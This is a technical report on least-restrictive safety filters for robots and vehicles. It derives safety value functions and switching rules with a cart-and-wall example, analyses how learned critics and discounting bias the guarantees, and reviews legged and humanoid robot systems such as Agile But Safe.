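# Least-restrictive safety filters that switch between a task policy and a learned fallback policy

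## How the filter works and what "least restrictive" guarantees in the exact case

A safety filter sits between a controller, which may be a trained neural network or a person holding a joystick, and the machine it controls. Many times a second, the controller proposes an action, the filter checks it, and the machine executes either that action or a replacement. Engineers put these filters on drones, walking robots, cars and aircraft, usually because nobody can prove that the controller itself is safe. The filter is meant to prevent only a short list of catastrophes, such as a collision or a fall, and does not check how well the controller does its job.

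A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each situation. A filtered system has a *task policy*, which pursues the goal but may propose unsafe actions, and a *fallback policy*, which takes over to avoid failure. A *least-restrictive* filter switches to the fallback policy only when the task policy's next action would make failure unavoidable. In newer systems, both the fallback policy and the number that triggers it are learned, usually by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. Learned numbers contain errors, but the theory of least-restrictive filters assumes they don't, and the guarantees people associate with these filters hold exactly only under that assumption.

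### States, failure and the safety value

The *state* s is a set of numbers, such as positions, speeds and joint angles, that is enough to predict what the machine and its surroundings will do next. The *action* a is what the controller sets at each control cycle, within the limits of the motors and brakes. The dynamics turn a state and an action into the next state, s′.

The example throughout is a cart driving at a wall. The state consists of the cart's distance x to the wall and its speed v towards the wall. The action is an acceleration between −4 m/s² (full brakes) and +2 m/s² (full throttle), which the cart keeps constant for a time step of 0.1 s. Once the cart has stopped, the brakes hold it, so it never rolls backwards.

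The designer first specifies the *failure set*, the states that the system must never enter. For the cart, these are the states with x below zero, where it has gone into the wall. The designer then chooses a *distance-to-failure function* l, which assigns each state a number that is negative exactly when the state is in the failure set. Usually l is a signed distance, and for the cart it is x.

On its own, l is a poor guide to danger. If the cart is 5 m from the wall and moving towards it at 8 m/s, l is 5, which looks safe, but stopping takes 8 m even under full braking, so the cart cannot avoid hitting the wall. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that puts many kinds of filter into one framework, makes the same point with a drone that has not yet crashed but is already unsafe because it is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

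The quantity that captures this is the *safety value* V. It is the lowest l that the system will meet from a state on if the best possible policy for safety acts from now on:

V(s) = max over policies of [ min over all times t ≥ 0 of l(s_t) ], starting from s_0 = s.

For the cart the best policy for safety is to brake fully until it stands still. Braking at 4 m/s² from speed v takes v²/(2 × 4) metres, so

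V = x − v²/8.

The value V is the gap, in metres, that would remain if the cart braked as hard as it could from this moment. At 8 m/s, V is 4 if the current gap is 12 m and −3 if it is 5 m.

The states with V at least 0 form the *safe set*. These are all the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. The set shrinks quickly as speed increases, because a cart moving twice as fast needs four times the distance to stop. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on methods for computing such values, shows the same effect for a car on a race track. In its model, which has five state variables, the safe region recedes from the track's edges as the car's speed increases.

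### The safety Bellman equation

The definition of V ranges over every policy and all future time, which makes it useless as a recipe. A recursion replaces it. The lowest l from now on is either the one the system has right now or the lowest one it will meet after the next step, whichever is smaller, and the best policy can influence only the second. Hence the *safety Bellman equation*:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

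The value here is a minimum over time, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation in reinforcement learning adds up rewards. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) points out that, with a sum, an optimal trajectory may run up a large cost as long as it also collects a large reward. A minimum rules this out because it depends only on the trajectory's worst moment, so doing well the rest of the time cannot make up for one second inside the wall.

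One way to solve the equation is to start from the guess V = l and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass extends the horizon by one time step. For the cart at 10 m and 8 m/s, the first guess is 10. After ten passes, which correspond to one second, the value has dropped to 4 because the braking cart travels 6 m in that time. After twenty passes it reaches 2 and stays there because the cart has stopped. Reinforcement learning normally uses a discounted version of this equation, which changes the value somewhat.

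The filter has to judge a particular action, so it needs one more quantity. The *safety critic* Q gives the lowest l that the system will meet if it takes action a now and the best safety policy acts afterwards:

Q(s, a) = min{ l(s), V(s′) }, and therefore V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a).

In the exact case, Q adds no information to V. But using V to check a proposed action requires a model of the dynamics to predict the next state s′, while Q can be evaluated directly from the state and action. Q is therefore the better choice when the dynamics are unknown.

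For the cart, Q has a form that is easy to read. Let d be the distance the cart covers during the time step. The distance to the wall falls by d, and v² changes by 2ad, so v²/8 changes by ad/4. Together:

Q(s, a) = V(s) − (1 + a/4) × d.

V already assumes full braking, so under full brakes the bracket is zero and V stays constant, however fast the cart is going. When the cart coasts, V falls by one metre for every metre travelled. At full throttle, it falls by a metre and a half for every metre travelled.

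### The switching rule

The filter executes a_task, the action that the task policy proposes, if Q(s, a_task) ≥ 0. Otherwise, it executes the action that maximizes Q(s, a).

So and colleagues prove a version of this rule that also covers requirements richer than "never fail". Wang and colleagues write it with V(s′) in place of Q, which is equivalent inside the safe set because l(s) cannot be negative there. They also give a continuous-time form, which depends only on the current state and switches when V(s) has fallen to zero. If a program with a finite time step uses that form, the filter reacts too late, as the cart example below shows.

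Suppose the task policy demands full throttle at every step, for ever. The cart starts 10 m from the wall at 8 m/s.

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | V (m) | Q of full throttle (m) | Executed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 10.00 | 8.0 | 2.000 | 0.785 | +2 |
| 0.1 | 9.19 | 8.2 | 0.785 | −0.460 | −4 |
| 0.2 | 8.39 | 7.8 | 0.785 | −0.400 | −4 |
| 0.9 | 3.91 | 5.0 | 0.785 | 0.020 | +2 |
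| 1.0 | 3.40 | 5.2 | 0.020 | −0.775 | −4 |
| 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.020 | 0.005 | +2 |
| 2.4 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.005 | −0.040 | −4 |
| 2.5 | 0.005 | 0.0 | 0.005 | −0.010 | −4 |

The table omits rows where the filter only continues braking. At 0.1 s the cart is still in the safe set and could brake to a stop 0.785 m short of the wall. After another 0.1 s of throttle, it would overshoot the wall by 0.46 m even if it then braked. A filter that tested only the current state would have allowed that step. This filter brakes instead, and V stays at 0.785 for eight steps while the cart slows. At 5 m/s, a step of throttle lowers V by less than its remaining value, so the filter allows one step and then brakes the cart to a standstill 2 cm from the wall. It then allows one last small movement. From 2.5 s on, the cart stands 5 mm from the wall while the task policy outputs full throttle and the filter blocks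 it at every step.

### The two exact properties

**A system that starts in the safe set stays there under any task policy.** Every state s in the safe set has V(s) ≥ 0. If the filter passes the task action, then Q(s, a_task) ≥ 0, and since Q is the smaller of l(s) and V(s′), V(s′) ≥ 0 as well. If the filter overrides the task action, it executes the action with the largest Q, which equals V(s) and is therefore at least 0, so again V(s′) ≥ 0. The next state is in the safe set in both cases, and the same argument applies at every later step. Since V never exceeds l, l also stays at or above 0, and the system never enters the failure set.

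The task policy matters to this argument only as a source of actions, so it can be random, half-trained, changing from one second to the next, or designed to crash.

**Every overridden action leads to a state from which no policy can avoid failure.** When V(s) ≥ 0 and Q(s, a_task) < 0, the negative term in the minimum must be V(s′), because l(s) ≥ V(s) ≥ 0. A negative V(s′) means that even the safest policy starting from s′ eventually enters the failure set.

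If any other filter passes this action in this state, the system moves to s′. From then on, that filter and its task policy together act as some policy, and every policy fails from s′. So a filter that is safe for all task policies must override the action too. "Least restrictive" means exactly this: in any safe state, the filter overrides only actions that every safe filter must override. It therefore never makes a *needless intervention*, which is an override of a safe action. By the first property, it also never makes a *missed intervention*, which is passing an action after which the fallback can no longer avoid failure.

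The two properties depend on different assumptions. Hsu and colleagues prove the first for any fallback policy, provided the filter meets two conditions. Its check must pass an action only if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards, and the filter must never execute an action that fails the check when the fallback's own action passes. The first property then holds even though the system may never use the fallback. The second property also requires the fallback to be the best possible one. If the cart's fallback brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 4, its stopping distance from 8 m/s is 16 m instead of 8 m. A filter that relies on this fallback keeps the cart just as safe, but it overrides many harmless actions between 8 m and 16 m from the wall.

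The guarantee assumes that the state is known, that some action attains the maximum in the Bellman equation, and that the dynamics match those assumed by the value function. Safety between time steps generally needs a separate check. The cart doesn't need one because it only moves towards the wall, so it is closest to the wall at the end of each step.

Wind, worn motors and other drivers break the assumption of known dynamics, and the standard fix is to model them as an opponent. V then becomes the lowest l under the best safety policy and the worst disturbance within stated bounds, and the filter passes an action only if V(s′) is at least 0 for every disturbance in those bounds. The first proof still holds, but the second property becomes weaker: an overridden action is now one that could lead to a state from which some disturbance within the bounds could force a failure, rather than one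 that makes failure certain. Wind is rarely as bad as the worst case, so the filter will stop many actions that would have been safe. It is still least restrictive among filters that guarantee safety against every disturbance in the bounds.

When the game includes an opponent, knowing that V is exactly 0 does not always tell us who wins. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, found that earlier theorems about these states were missing conditions. In their example, the controller can win from some states with V = 0, while the disturbance wins from others. They do not think practitioners need to worry, and it is hard to see why anyone would run a real machine with no safety margin. For the cart, V = 0 means coming to rest with the bumper touching the wall, which the definition of l counts as safe.

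### What the property leaves open

Both properties concern when the filter acts, not how much it changes the action. At 0.1 s in the cart table, the task policy's output was +2 m/s² and the filter applied −4 m/s². Solving Q = 0 for the acceleration shows that any value up to about −0.17 m/s² would have kept the cart in the safe set for that step, so releasing the throttle and braking lightly would have been enough.

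A filter that made this smaller correction would be just as "least restrictive" as one that brakes fully. The formal statement by Hsu and colleagues requires the filter to leave safe actions alone, and allows any safe action as the replacement for an unsafe one. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) use this freedom in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, where they write out the full set of safe actions at a state and derive several filters that choose differently from it. Choosing the action with the largest Q is the simplest option, but it is generally the most drastic and makes control jerky at the boundary of the safe set.

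The exact filter is least restrictive at each state, but this does not guarantee the fewest interventions over a whole run. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters by their "filter-inactive sets", the states in which each leaves the task action unchanged, and takes a larger set to mean that a filter intervenes less often. By the second property, the exact filter has the largest such set within the safe set that any safe filter can have. The paper's interpretation is correct when filters are compared state by state, but it can fail over time because filters that act differently now lead to different states later.

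The exact filter can override the task policy more times over a run than a stricter filter would. Suppose the cart's task policy commands full throttle at 7 m/s or more and full braking below that. Starting from 10 m and 8 m/s, the exact filter allows the first command and must then override the next four, at 8.2, 7.8, 7.4 and 7.0 m/s. A stricter filter that requires a Q of at least 1 m overrides immediately at 8.0 m/s, then at 7.6 and 7.2 m/s, after which the task policy brakes without intervention. The stricter filter therefore intervenes three times instead of four, even though its first override was unnecessary.

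A filter that was optimal over the whole run would have to anticipate such situations. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues define this ideal filter as the one that keeps the system safe while minimizing the total change to the task policy's actions over all time. They explain that it can rarely be built because it would need to know the task policy's future actions, which depend on a feedback loop, a learning algorithm or a human. The total change may also be infinite. With the cart parked at the wall, for example, the change accumulates without end because no safe filter can grant that task policy full throttle indefinitely.

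Hsu and colleagues show that a task policy acting through the exact filter can still achieve the best performance possible for any safe policy. An optimal safe policy proposes only safe actions, so the filter never overrides it. This justifies designing the filter without knowing the task. But the result applies to the best task policy for the filtered system, and the one a builder already has may perform badly with the filter, like the full-throttle cart that ends up stopped at a wall.

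In a less artificial case from So and colleagues, two agents on a grid had to avoid walls and stay exactly two cells apart while one went for coffee or tea and the other worked through a list of errands. With a filter that enforced only the safety rule, the agents stayed safe but deadlocked, and the errands never got done. A small Crazyflie drone with the same kind of filter also stayed safe but failed its assignment.

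They address this by including the assignment in the value, so that the filter blocks any action after which the assignment would be impossible. The system may still never complete the assignment. For example, suppose a system has two states, 0 and 1, can move to either in a single step, and must eventually visit state 1. Staying in 0 for one more step never makes the visit impossible, so the filter allows a task policy that always stays there, and the system never reaches state 1. Adding a deadline fixes this, as So and colleagues show, because at some point another delay would make success impossible and the filter intervenes.

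### Where the idea comes from

Software engineers arrived at the switching arrangement while working on the problem of code that nobody can verify. Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) summarises as a switch between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha states the rule in terms close to those above. The system rejects a command that might lead to instability and lets any other through, even when nobody can tell whether it is correct. His practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller specific to the aircraft and a secondary controller that uses Boeing 747 control laws with more than 25 years of service. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within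 the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

In Simplex, the assurance comes from a fallback that is simple, old and well understood. The filters in this report keep the Simplex architecture but use a learned fallback, which has none of these properties, so they lose the architecture's original justification. In exchange, the learned fallback can handle machines for which no simple fallback exists.

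The value function and the term "least restrictive" come from control theory and game theory. In the early 1950s, Rufus Isaacs at the RAND Corporation studied pursuit and evasion as games between a controller and an opponent. He showed that the yes-or-no question of whether the evader escapes can be answered by solving for a continuous quantity, the smallest distance between pursuer and evader. Going from the failure set to l and V is the same step. Alonzo Church posed a related discrete problem in 1962 while working on digital circuits. For finite systems, it is solved by starting with all permitted states, removing those from which the environment can force the system out of the remaining set, and repeating until nothing changes.

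Lygeros and colleagues (1999), in *Controllers for reachability specifications for hybrid systems*, used optimal control to find the whole class of least-restrictive controllers for a safety requirement, so that a designer could pursue lower-priority goals within that class. Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry (2000), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*, applied the idea to aircraft conflicts, autopilot modes and car platoons. Their controller gives a set of permitted actions for each state. It permits every action inside the safe set, and on the boundary only those that keep the value V from falling whatever the disturbance does. The mathematics is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, after the differential equation that V satisfies in continuous time.

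The classical method for solving that equation stores V on a grid over all states. With 100 points along each axis, the cart needs 10,000 grid points, and a system with six state variables needs a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for general nonlinear systems at about six continuous variables. A walking robot or a hand holding an object has too many for this method.

Neural networks avoid this problem because they need no grid. Borquez and colleagues used one to represent the value for a rocket landing model with six state variables, and trained it in about two hours on a single graphics card. Their method still requires the equations of motion. Reinforcement learning needs only a machine or a simulator to try actions on, and Wang and colleagues recommend it for systems that are accessible only as a black box. The result is an estimate of V or Q, and neither proof above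 applies to an estimate. Hsu and colleagues state that learned critics have proved useful in this role in practice but come with no guarantees by themselves.

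## Choosing what the safety value measures and training the fallback

The exact value V assumes that the best possible safety policy takes over. A real filter hands control to a particular fallback policy, often an imperfect neural network, and the value that triggers the handover may predict outcomes under a third policy. Researchers use similar names for all these values, so a builder first has to decide which policy's outcomes the value should predict.

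### Three values a network can learn

For any policy π, let V_π(s) be the lowest l that the system will meet if π controls it from state s on. Putting different policies in place of π gives three values:

- **V_best** belongs to the best possible safety policy and is the V of the exact theory.
- **V_fallback** belongs to the fallback that the filter will actually use.
- **V_task** belongs to the task policy when nobody overrides it.

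The cart example shows how much they can differ. Suppose its fallback brakes at only 2 m/s², and its task policy coasts until the wall is 10 m away and then brakes at 3 m/s². The cart is 12 m from the wall and moving at 8 m/s.

| Value | For the cart | Below zero | Zero or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| V_best | 12 − 8 = +4 m | No policy can avoid failure | Some policy can avoid failure |
| V_fallback | 12 − 16 = −4 m | This fallback fails, though a better one might not | This fallback can rescue the system |
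| V_task | 10 − 10.67 = −0.67 m | The task policy fails unless something overrides it | The task policy needs no rescue |

Only V_fallback shows whether the fallback can keep the system safe. A filter that relied on V_best would let this cart drive several more metres and then hand control to a fallback that was already too weak to stop it.

V_task does not depend on the fallback, and it can become negative too early or too late. The cart's task policy always starts braking at 10 m, so at 8 m/s V_task is −0.67 even when the wall is 100 m away, and a filter triggered by V_task would intervene long before it needs to. V_task can also become negative too late. As long as the task policy drives and nothing unexpected happens, V_task cannot change from positive to negative, because it describes the future that the task policy is already producing. It drops below zero when something unexpected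 happens, such as a person stepping out from behind a door, and by then it may be too late for any fallback. If a wall appears 5 m in front of a cart moving at 8 m/s, V_task and V_best become negative at the same moment.

V_task also has to be relearned for every new task policy. The definitions of V_best and V_fallback do not depend on the task policy, although the data used to learn them may depend on it.

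### Training the critic and the fallback together

Training starts with labels for failure. If a simulator reports the distance to the nearest obstacle, that distance can serve as l. Often the only label is yes or no, which leaves l flat everywhere except at the failure itself. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, had this problem with a simulated humanoid that must put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. They trained a classifier to output positive numbers for safe images and negative numbers for failures. One part of its loss penalizes outputs too close to zero, and another keeps the slope between safe and failed examples near a chosen size so that the output changes gradually.

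The system then acts in the simulator, and the training program stores each step as a state, an action, the value of l and the next state. For each stored step, it computes a target for the safety critic:

y = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }.

The program adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. In terms of V, this solves the discounted safety Bellman equation:

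V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and can be read as the probability that the episode continues for another step. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends now and only the current value of l counts.

Without γ, the equation has wrong solutions. For example, if l is never below −10, setting V to −10 in every state satisfies it, because the minimum is then always −10. Starting from V = l avoids this in exact calculations, but a neural network starts from more or less random guesses. With γ below 1, each pass multiplies the largest difference in any state between two guesses for V by at most γ, so every starting guess leads to the same solution.

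The target also contains a maximum over actions, which the program can find by trying every action when there are only a few discrete ones. For continuous actions such as accelerations, it trains a second network, the *actor*, which outputs one action for each state. The program adjusts the actor to raise Q, and uses the actor's action in the target instead of searching for the maximum. The trained actor is the fallback policy. Tabbara and colleagues used standard algorithms, DDQN for discrete actions and DDPG for continuous ones. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) applies the same discounted critic and learned fallback to a robotic hand.

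A critic trained this way estimates the value of the current actor, even though the update is written for the best policy. In Li's (2026) master's thesis, *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, the actor estimates the safest policy and the critic estimates how safe that policy is. If the actor stops improving at a mediocre policy, a well-trained critic ends up near V_fallback instead of V_best. This suits a filter because the critic then estimates the value of the policy that will take over. That is no longer true if the builder later replaces the fallback but keeps the old critic.

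### Training inside a learned world model

When a machine is too hard to simulate, or a robot observes only camera images, a *world model* can replace the simulator. A world model is a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts the next z from the current z and an action.

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *AnySafe*. The builder first trains the world model on recorded images and actions, then trains a failure classifier that gives l for each latent state. Next, the builder trains the critic and actor entirely on the world model's predictions, using the discounted update with z in place of s. When the robot runs, the filter encodes the current image, predicts the next latent state under the task action, and overrides the action if that state's value is too low. In their own version, the failure set is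 also an input. The user supplies a picture of what the robot must avoid, and l measures how different the predicted state is from that picture.

Tabbara and colleagues compared this one-step prediction with evaluating Q directly on the proposed action. Prediction was likely to work better when the vision network suited the world model, and Q was preferable otherwise. They also found that continuing to train the vision network along with the filter substantially improved collision avoidance. But this extra training changes what the latent numbers mean, so the world model trained on the old ones no longer works. A builder who wants the better vision network has to use Q or retrain the world model.

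Li applied the method to a Unitree G1 humanoid with a camera and a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The filter sends three commands to an existing walking controller instead of controlling the robot's joints directly: forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. This makes the fallback much easier to learn, but the fallback can only steer the robot around obstacles and has to leave balance to the walking controller. Li tested the filters on the real robot before and after fine-tuning them on recordings of physical demonstrations.

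The safety value is only as accurate as the predicted future it depends on. The failure labels in such systems mark only failures visible in the images, so a hazard outside the camera's view does not lower l.

### Discounting makes the avoid-only value optimistic

The discount that makes learning possible also changes the answer. Suppose that l is +1 until an unavoidable failure, where it is −1. At the failure the value is −1, and one step earlier it is (1 − γ) × 1 + γ × (−1) = 1 − 2γ. Repeating the calculation gives the value k steps before the failure:

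V = 1 − 2γ^k.

The true value is −1 at all of these steps. The discounted value is positive 7 or more steps before the failure with γ = 0.9, and 69 or more steps before it with γ = 0.99. For a controller that runs 50 times a second, these thresholds are 0.14 s and about 1.4 s. Even a perfectly trained critic therefore classifies a state as safe if failure is unavoidable but at least that far away.

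A smoother l doesn't remove the problem. A cart 5 m from the wall and moving towards it at 8 m/s will hit it in under 0.8 s however hard it brakes, and the true safety value is −3. If the cart can continue through the wall in simulation, so that l keeps falling, the discounted value is +0.80 with γ = 0.9, which has the wrong sign, and −2.45 with γ = 0.99.

Any error from discounting makes the safety value too high. The discounted update mixes the future minimum with the current l, which is never lower than the true value, so the result can't be lower either. Discounting can therefore make a doomed state look safe, so that the filter fails to intervene, but it never makes a safe state look unsafe.

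The usual remedy is to start with a low γ and raise it towards 1 during training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated G1 in *λ-Reachability*. They learned V_task for a walking policy, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99. On flat ground, the network classified as safe 49% of the states from which the policy went on to fail. On rough ground or with moving obstacles, the figure was about 60%.

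Their own method replaces the one-step target with the worst l over a random number of future steps, 100 on average before a cap is applied, and uses the network's estimate only for the steps after that. The error fell to 0.2% on flat ground and to about 6% in the other two tasks. The gain was smaller on the real robot, where the error was 20% instead of 45% when people pushed it and 31% instead of 72% when they threw balls at it.

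Chen and colleagues attribute the baseline's poor performance to slow learning, because each one-step update carries information about a failure back by only one step. As evidence, they report that a one-step version of their own method, which they describe as undiscounted, did about as badly. But their formula still drops the next state's estimate with probability 1 − δ, and at their default δ of 0.99 this has the same average effect as a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the error caused by slow learning from the error caused by the discount.

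Other researchers change the score. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses an ordinary discounted sum of rewards, in which a fixed penalty for failure fades with distance in the same way. To offset the discount, the method makes the penalty grow with the time t since the episode began, as 1/(γ^t (1 − γ)). With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100 at the start and about 15,000 after 500 steps, so the method has to limit episode length. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) drops the discount and learns only whether a policy will fail. This removes the bias, but it no longer guarantees that every starting guess leads to the same solution.

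### A reach-avoid value has the opposite bias

Many fallbacks have a definite end, such as standing still. The value can then measure whether the system will reach a target set without failing on the way. This is a *reach-avoid* value. Let g be a number that is positive inside the target set and negative outside it. With the sign used here, the discounted equation of Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, is

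V(s) = (1 − γ) min{ l(s), g(s) } + γ min{ l(s), max{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) } }.

Discounting pulls the value down because a system outside the target set would count as unsuccessful if the episode ended now. Suppose that no failure threatens and that g is −1 until the system reaches the target k steps later, where g is +1. The value is then 2γ^k − 1, the mirror image of the earlier result. With γ = 0.9, a robot that needs 7 steps to come to rest gets a negative value, so it counts as unable to stop.

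Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues prove that the states with an acceptable discounted value always lie within the true reach-avoid set, and that the gap closes as γ approaches 1. They note that the avoid-only version lacks this guarantee. The discount therefore causes needless interventions in a reach-avoid filter but missed ones in an avoid-only filter. However, a reach-avoid value covers only the time until the system reaches the target. It works as a safety value if the system can then stay in the target set. A standing robot usually can, but an aircraft can't stay at a waypoint it has reached.

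The bias also depends on how the discount enters the formula. Li, Gong and Herbert (2025), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, shrink each future margin towards zero before comparing it with the others. This doesn't change the margin's sign, so their reach-avoid set is exact for any discount. The success measure in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives the correct set, because it stays above zero wherever success is possible. But with a discount of 0.99 and a target 500 steps away, it is below 0.01, so a network's errors can easily exceed it.

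This trick does not work for avoid-only values. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes that, with its form of discounting, every safe state has an avoid value of exactly 0, whether it is close to failure or far from it. The method therefore uses no discount for avoid-only values.

Random dynamics cause a similar pair of opposite errors. Suppose that l is 1 now and that the next state is equally likely to have a value of 3 or −1. The worst l will be 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, which averages to 0. The one-step update instead averages the two values first, which gives 1, and then takes the minimum of that and the current l. The result is 1, which is too optimistic for a system that fails half the time. AnySafe's update takes this average whenever its world model is random. Feng, Singh and colleagues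 (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, prove that averaging first makes the estimate too pessimistic when the value measures reaching a target.

### Agile But Safe

*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of value matters, using a switching system built for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The task policy, called the "agile policy", moves the robot towards a goal among obstacles at up to 3.1 m/s and has some ability to avoid collisions. The system uses a value network to determine when to switch to a recovery policy.

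The value is a reach-avoid version of V_task. With the sign used here, it is positive if the agile policy will reach the goal in time without a collision. He and colleagues first trained the agile policy, then recorded 200,000 episodes of it and fitted the value to the recordings. This was simpler than learning V_best because it needed no maximum over actions. They set the discount factor γ to 0.999999, so discounting hardly matters in episodes of 7 to 9 seconds.

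The recovery policy has no information about obstacles. He et al. trained it to match a commanded velocity as quickly as possible, starting from forward speeds of up to 5.5 m/s, and allowed the robot's knees to touch the ground for harder braking. To choose the command, a search finds the forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate that would bring the robot closest to the goal over the next 0.05 s, provided that the value network still gives a safe value when the command replaces the robot's actual velocity.

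The search therefore checks whether the agile policy would succeed from the present position if the robot were already moving as commanded. Changing velocity takes time and distance, and the safety value doesn't account for this transition. He et al. assume that the recovery policy is good enough to keep the transition short. If it isn't, the robot can hit something while carrying out a command that the network rated as safe.

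They tested the system in 10,000 simulated episodes for each of three training runs, with eight obstacles packed more tightly than in most of the training.

| | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| With value network and recovery policy | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |

The filter prevented about three quarters of the collisions, but most of the robots it kept from colliding then ran out of time. The success rate therefore rose by only 1.8 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs. The filter is still worth using for a fast robot near people, because stopping short of the goal does less harm than running into someone. In real-world tests, the full system succeeded in 9 or 10 out of 10 runs at each of three sites.

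He et al. attribute the timeouts to dense obstacles that form dead ends. The definition of the safety value may also contribute. The value is negative if the agile policy would collide or would fail to reach the goal, so the recovery policy can take over when the robot is stuck but in no danger.

Gradual failure labels accounted for most of the reduction in collisions, but also for most of the timeouts. A collision is a yes-or-no event, so He and colleagues relabelled the last ten steps before each one to make l fall gradually from 0.8 to −1. Without this change, the value network missed collisions with the sides of obstacles, and the collision rate was 14.7%, compared with 5.7% with the gradual labels. The success rate was slightly higher without them, at 81.7%, which leaves under 4% for timeouts.

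### What later legged and humanoid systems do

*REASAN* (2025), a later navigation system for legged robots, lists the extra parts that Agile But Safe needs: a value network, a recovery policy and an optimization that runs while the robot moves. Several humanoid systems from 2026 keep a separate fallback but drop the optimization, and learn V_fallback instead of V_task.

Cutting the power makes a humanoid fall over, so its emergency stop has to be a policy that brings it to a stable stance. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) define the safety value as the probability that this policy succeeds within a time limit without a fall or a forbidden collision. To get labels, they put a simulated G1 into states recorded during its normal task, run the stop policy and record whether it succeeds. One run per state is enough because a network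 trained on many such yes-or-no outcomes learns the probability. Because the labels are actual outcomes, no discount biases them, though simulator errors still can. Most states are easy to stop from, so the method collects more data where the current network makes its largest errors.

In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) also learn the stop policy, and they estimate both its probability of success and a reach-avoid value. The robot attempts to stop only if both estimates have been favorable over the last few readings. Otherwise it switches to a second fallback, which damps the joints and lets the robot go down. In simulation, the stop policy succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from human motion recordings that it had not trained on.

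The combined rule approved 3.89% of the stops that were bound to fail, and 99.78% of the stops it approved succeeded. If both figures refer to the same set of episodes, the rule approved only about two thirds of the stops that would have worked, and the robot would have gone to the ground unnecessarily in the other third. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a controlled fall is compared with a failed stop.

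Long and colleagues show that the training data for V_fallback matter, even though its definition doesn't depend on the task policy. When they trained on states from walking and tested on states from a policy that imitates human motions, the robot fell in 1.3% of stops. When they swapped the training and test states, it fell in 8.0% of stops, and the estimates were clearly less accurate.

Feng and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary runs give overly optimistic values in unfamiliar states, which a robot enters when something goes wrong. Placing a simulated humanoid in random poses can make its limbs overlap with the floor, which causes the simulator to produce nonsense. To collect data on these states, they instead train a separate policy to push the robot into states that the network is unsure about, while avoiding those already known to be hopeless. They then run the balancing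 fallback from there to see whether it recovers within 3 s. The finished monitor treats any state that is still unfamiliar as unrecoverable.

A planner can use the same kind of label. In *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026), a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot plans only 0.2 s ahead, about 0.3 m at its commanded speed. The method judges whether the end of such a short plan is safe by using data from recovery runs that start there and continue until the robot passes the obstacle, comes within 2 cm of it, loses its footing or runs out of time.

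Other systems from 2026 learn an approximation of V_best and use it to correct actions. *FAITH* (2026) learns the correction itself, so the robot does not need to search for one while it runs. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for the action accepted by the critic that is closest to the task policy's proposal, and uses the learned fallback only if the search finds none.

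## What survives when the value function is only approximate

Neither exact property is guaranteed once the value function contains errors. How much of each still holds depends on the size and direction of the errors, and on how well the learned fallback performs once it takes over.

### What an error does to each property

Let V_learned and Q_learned be the network's estimates of V and Q. Suppose a builder trains the cart's critic in a simulator whose brakes reach 5 m/s², while the real brakes reach only 4 m/s². V_learned is then x − v²/10. At 8 m/s, this formula gives a stopping distance of 6.4 m instead of the true 8 m, so V_learned overestimates V by 1.6 m. When the cart is 7 m from the wall at that speed, V_learned is +0.6 m and V is −1 m.

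If the task policy lets the cart coast towards the wall at 8 m/s, this filter intervenes between 7.2 m and 6.4 m from it, depending on where the time steps fall. The cart then brakes as hard as it can and hits the wall at 2.5 to 3.6 m/s. The proof of the first property uses the safety of the present state to show that the next state is safe. After a single missed intervention, the proof no longer applies, and no later intervention can prevent failure, because every policy fails from a state with negative V.

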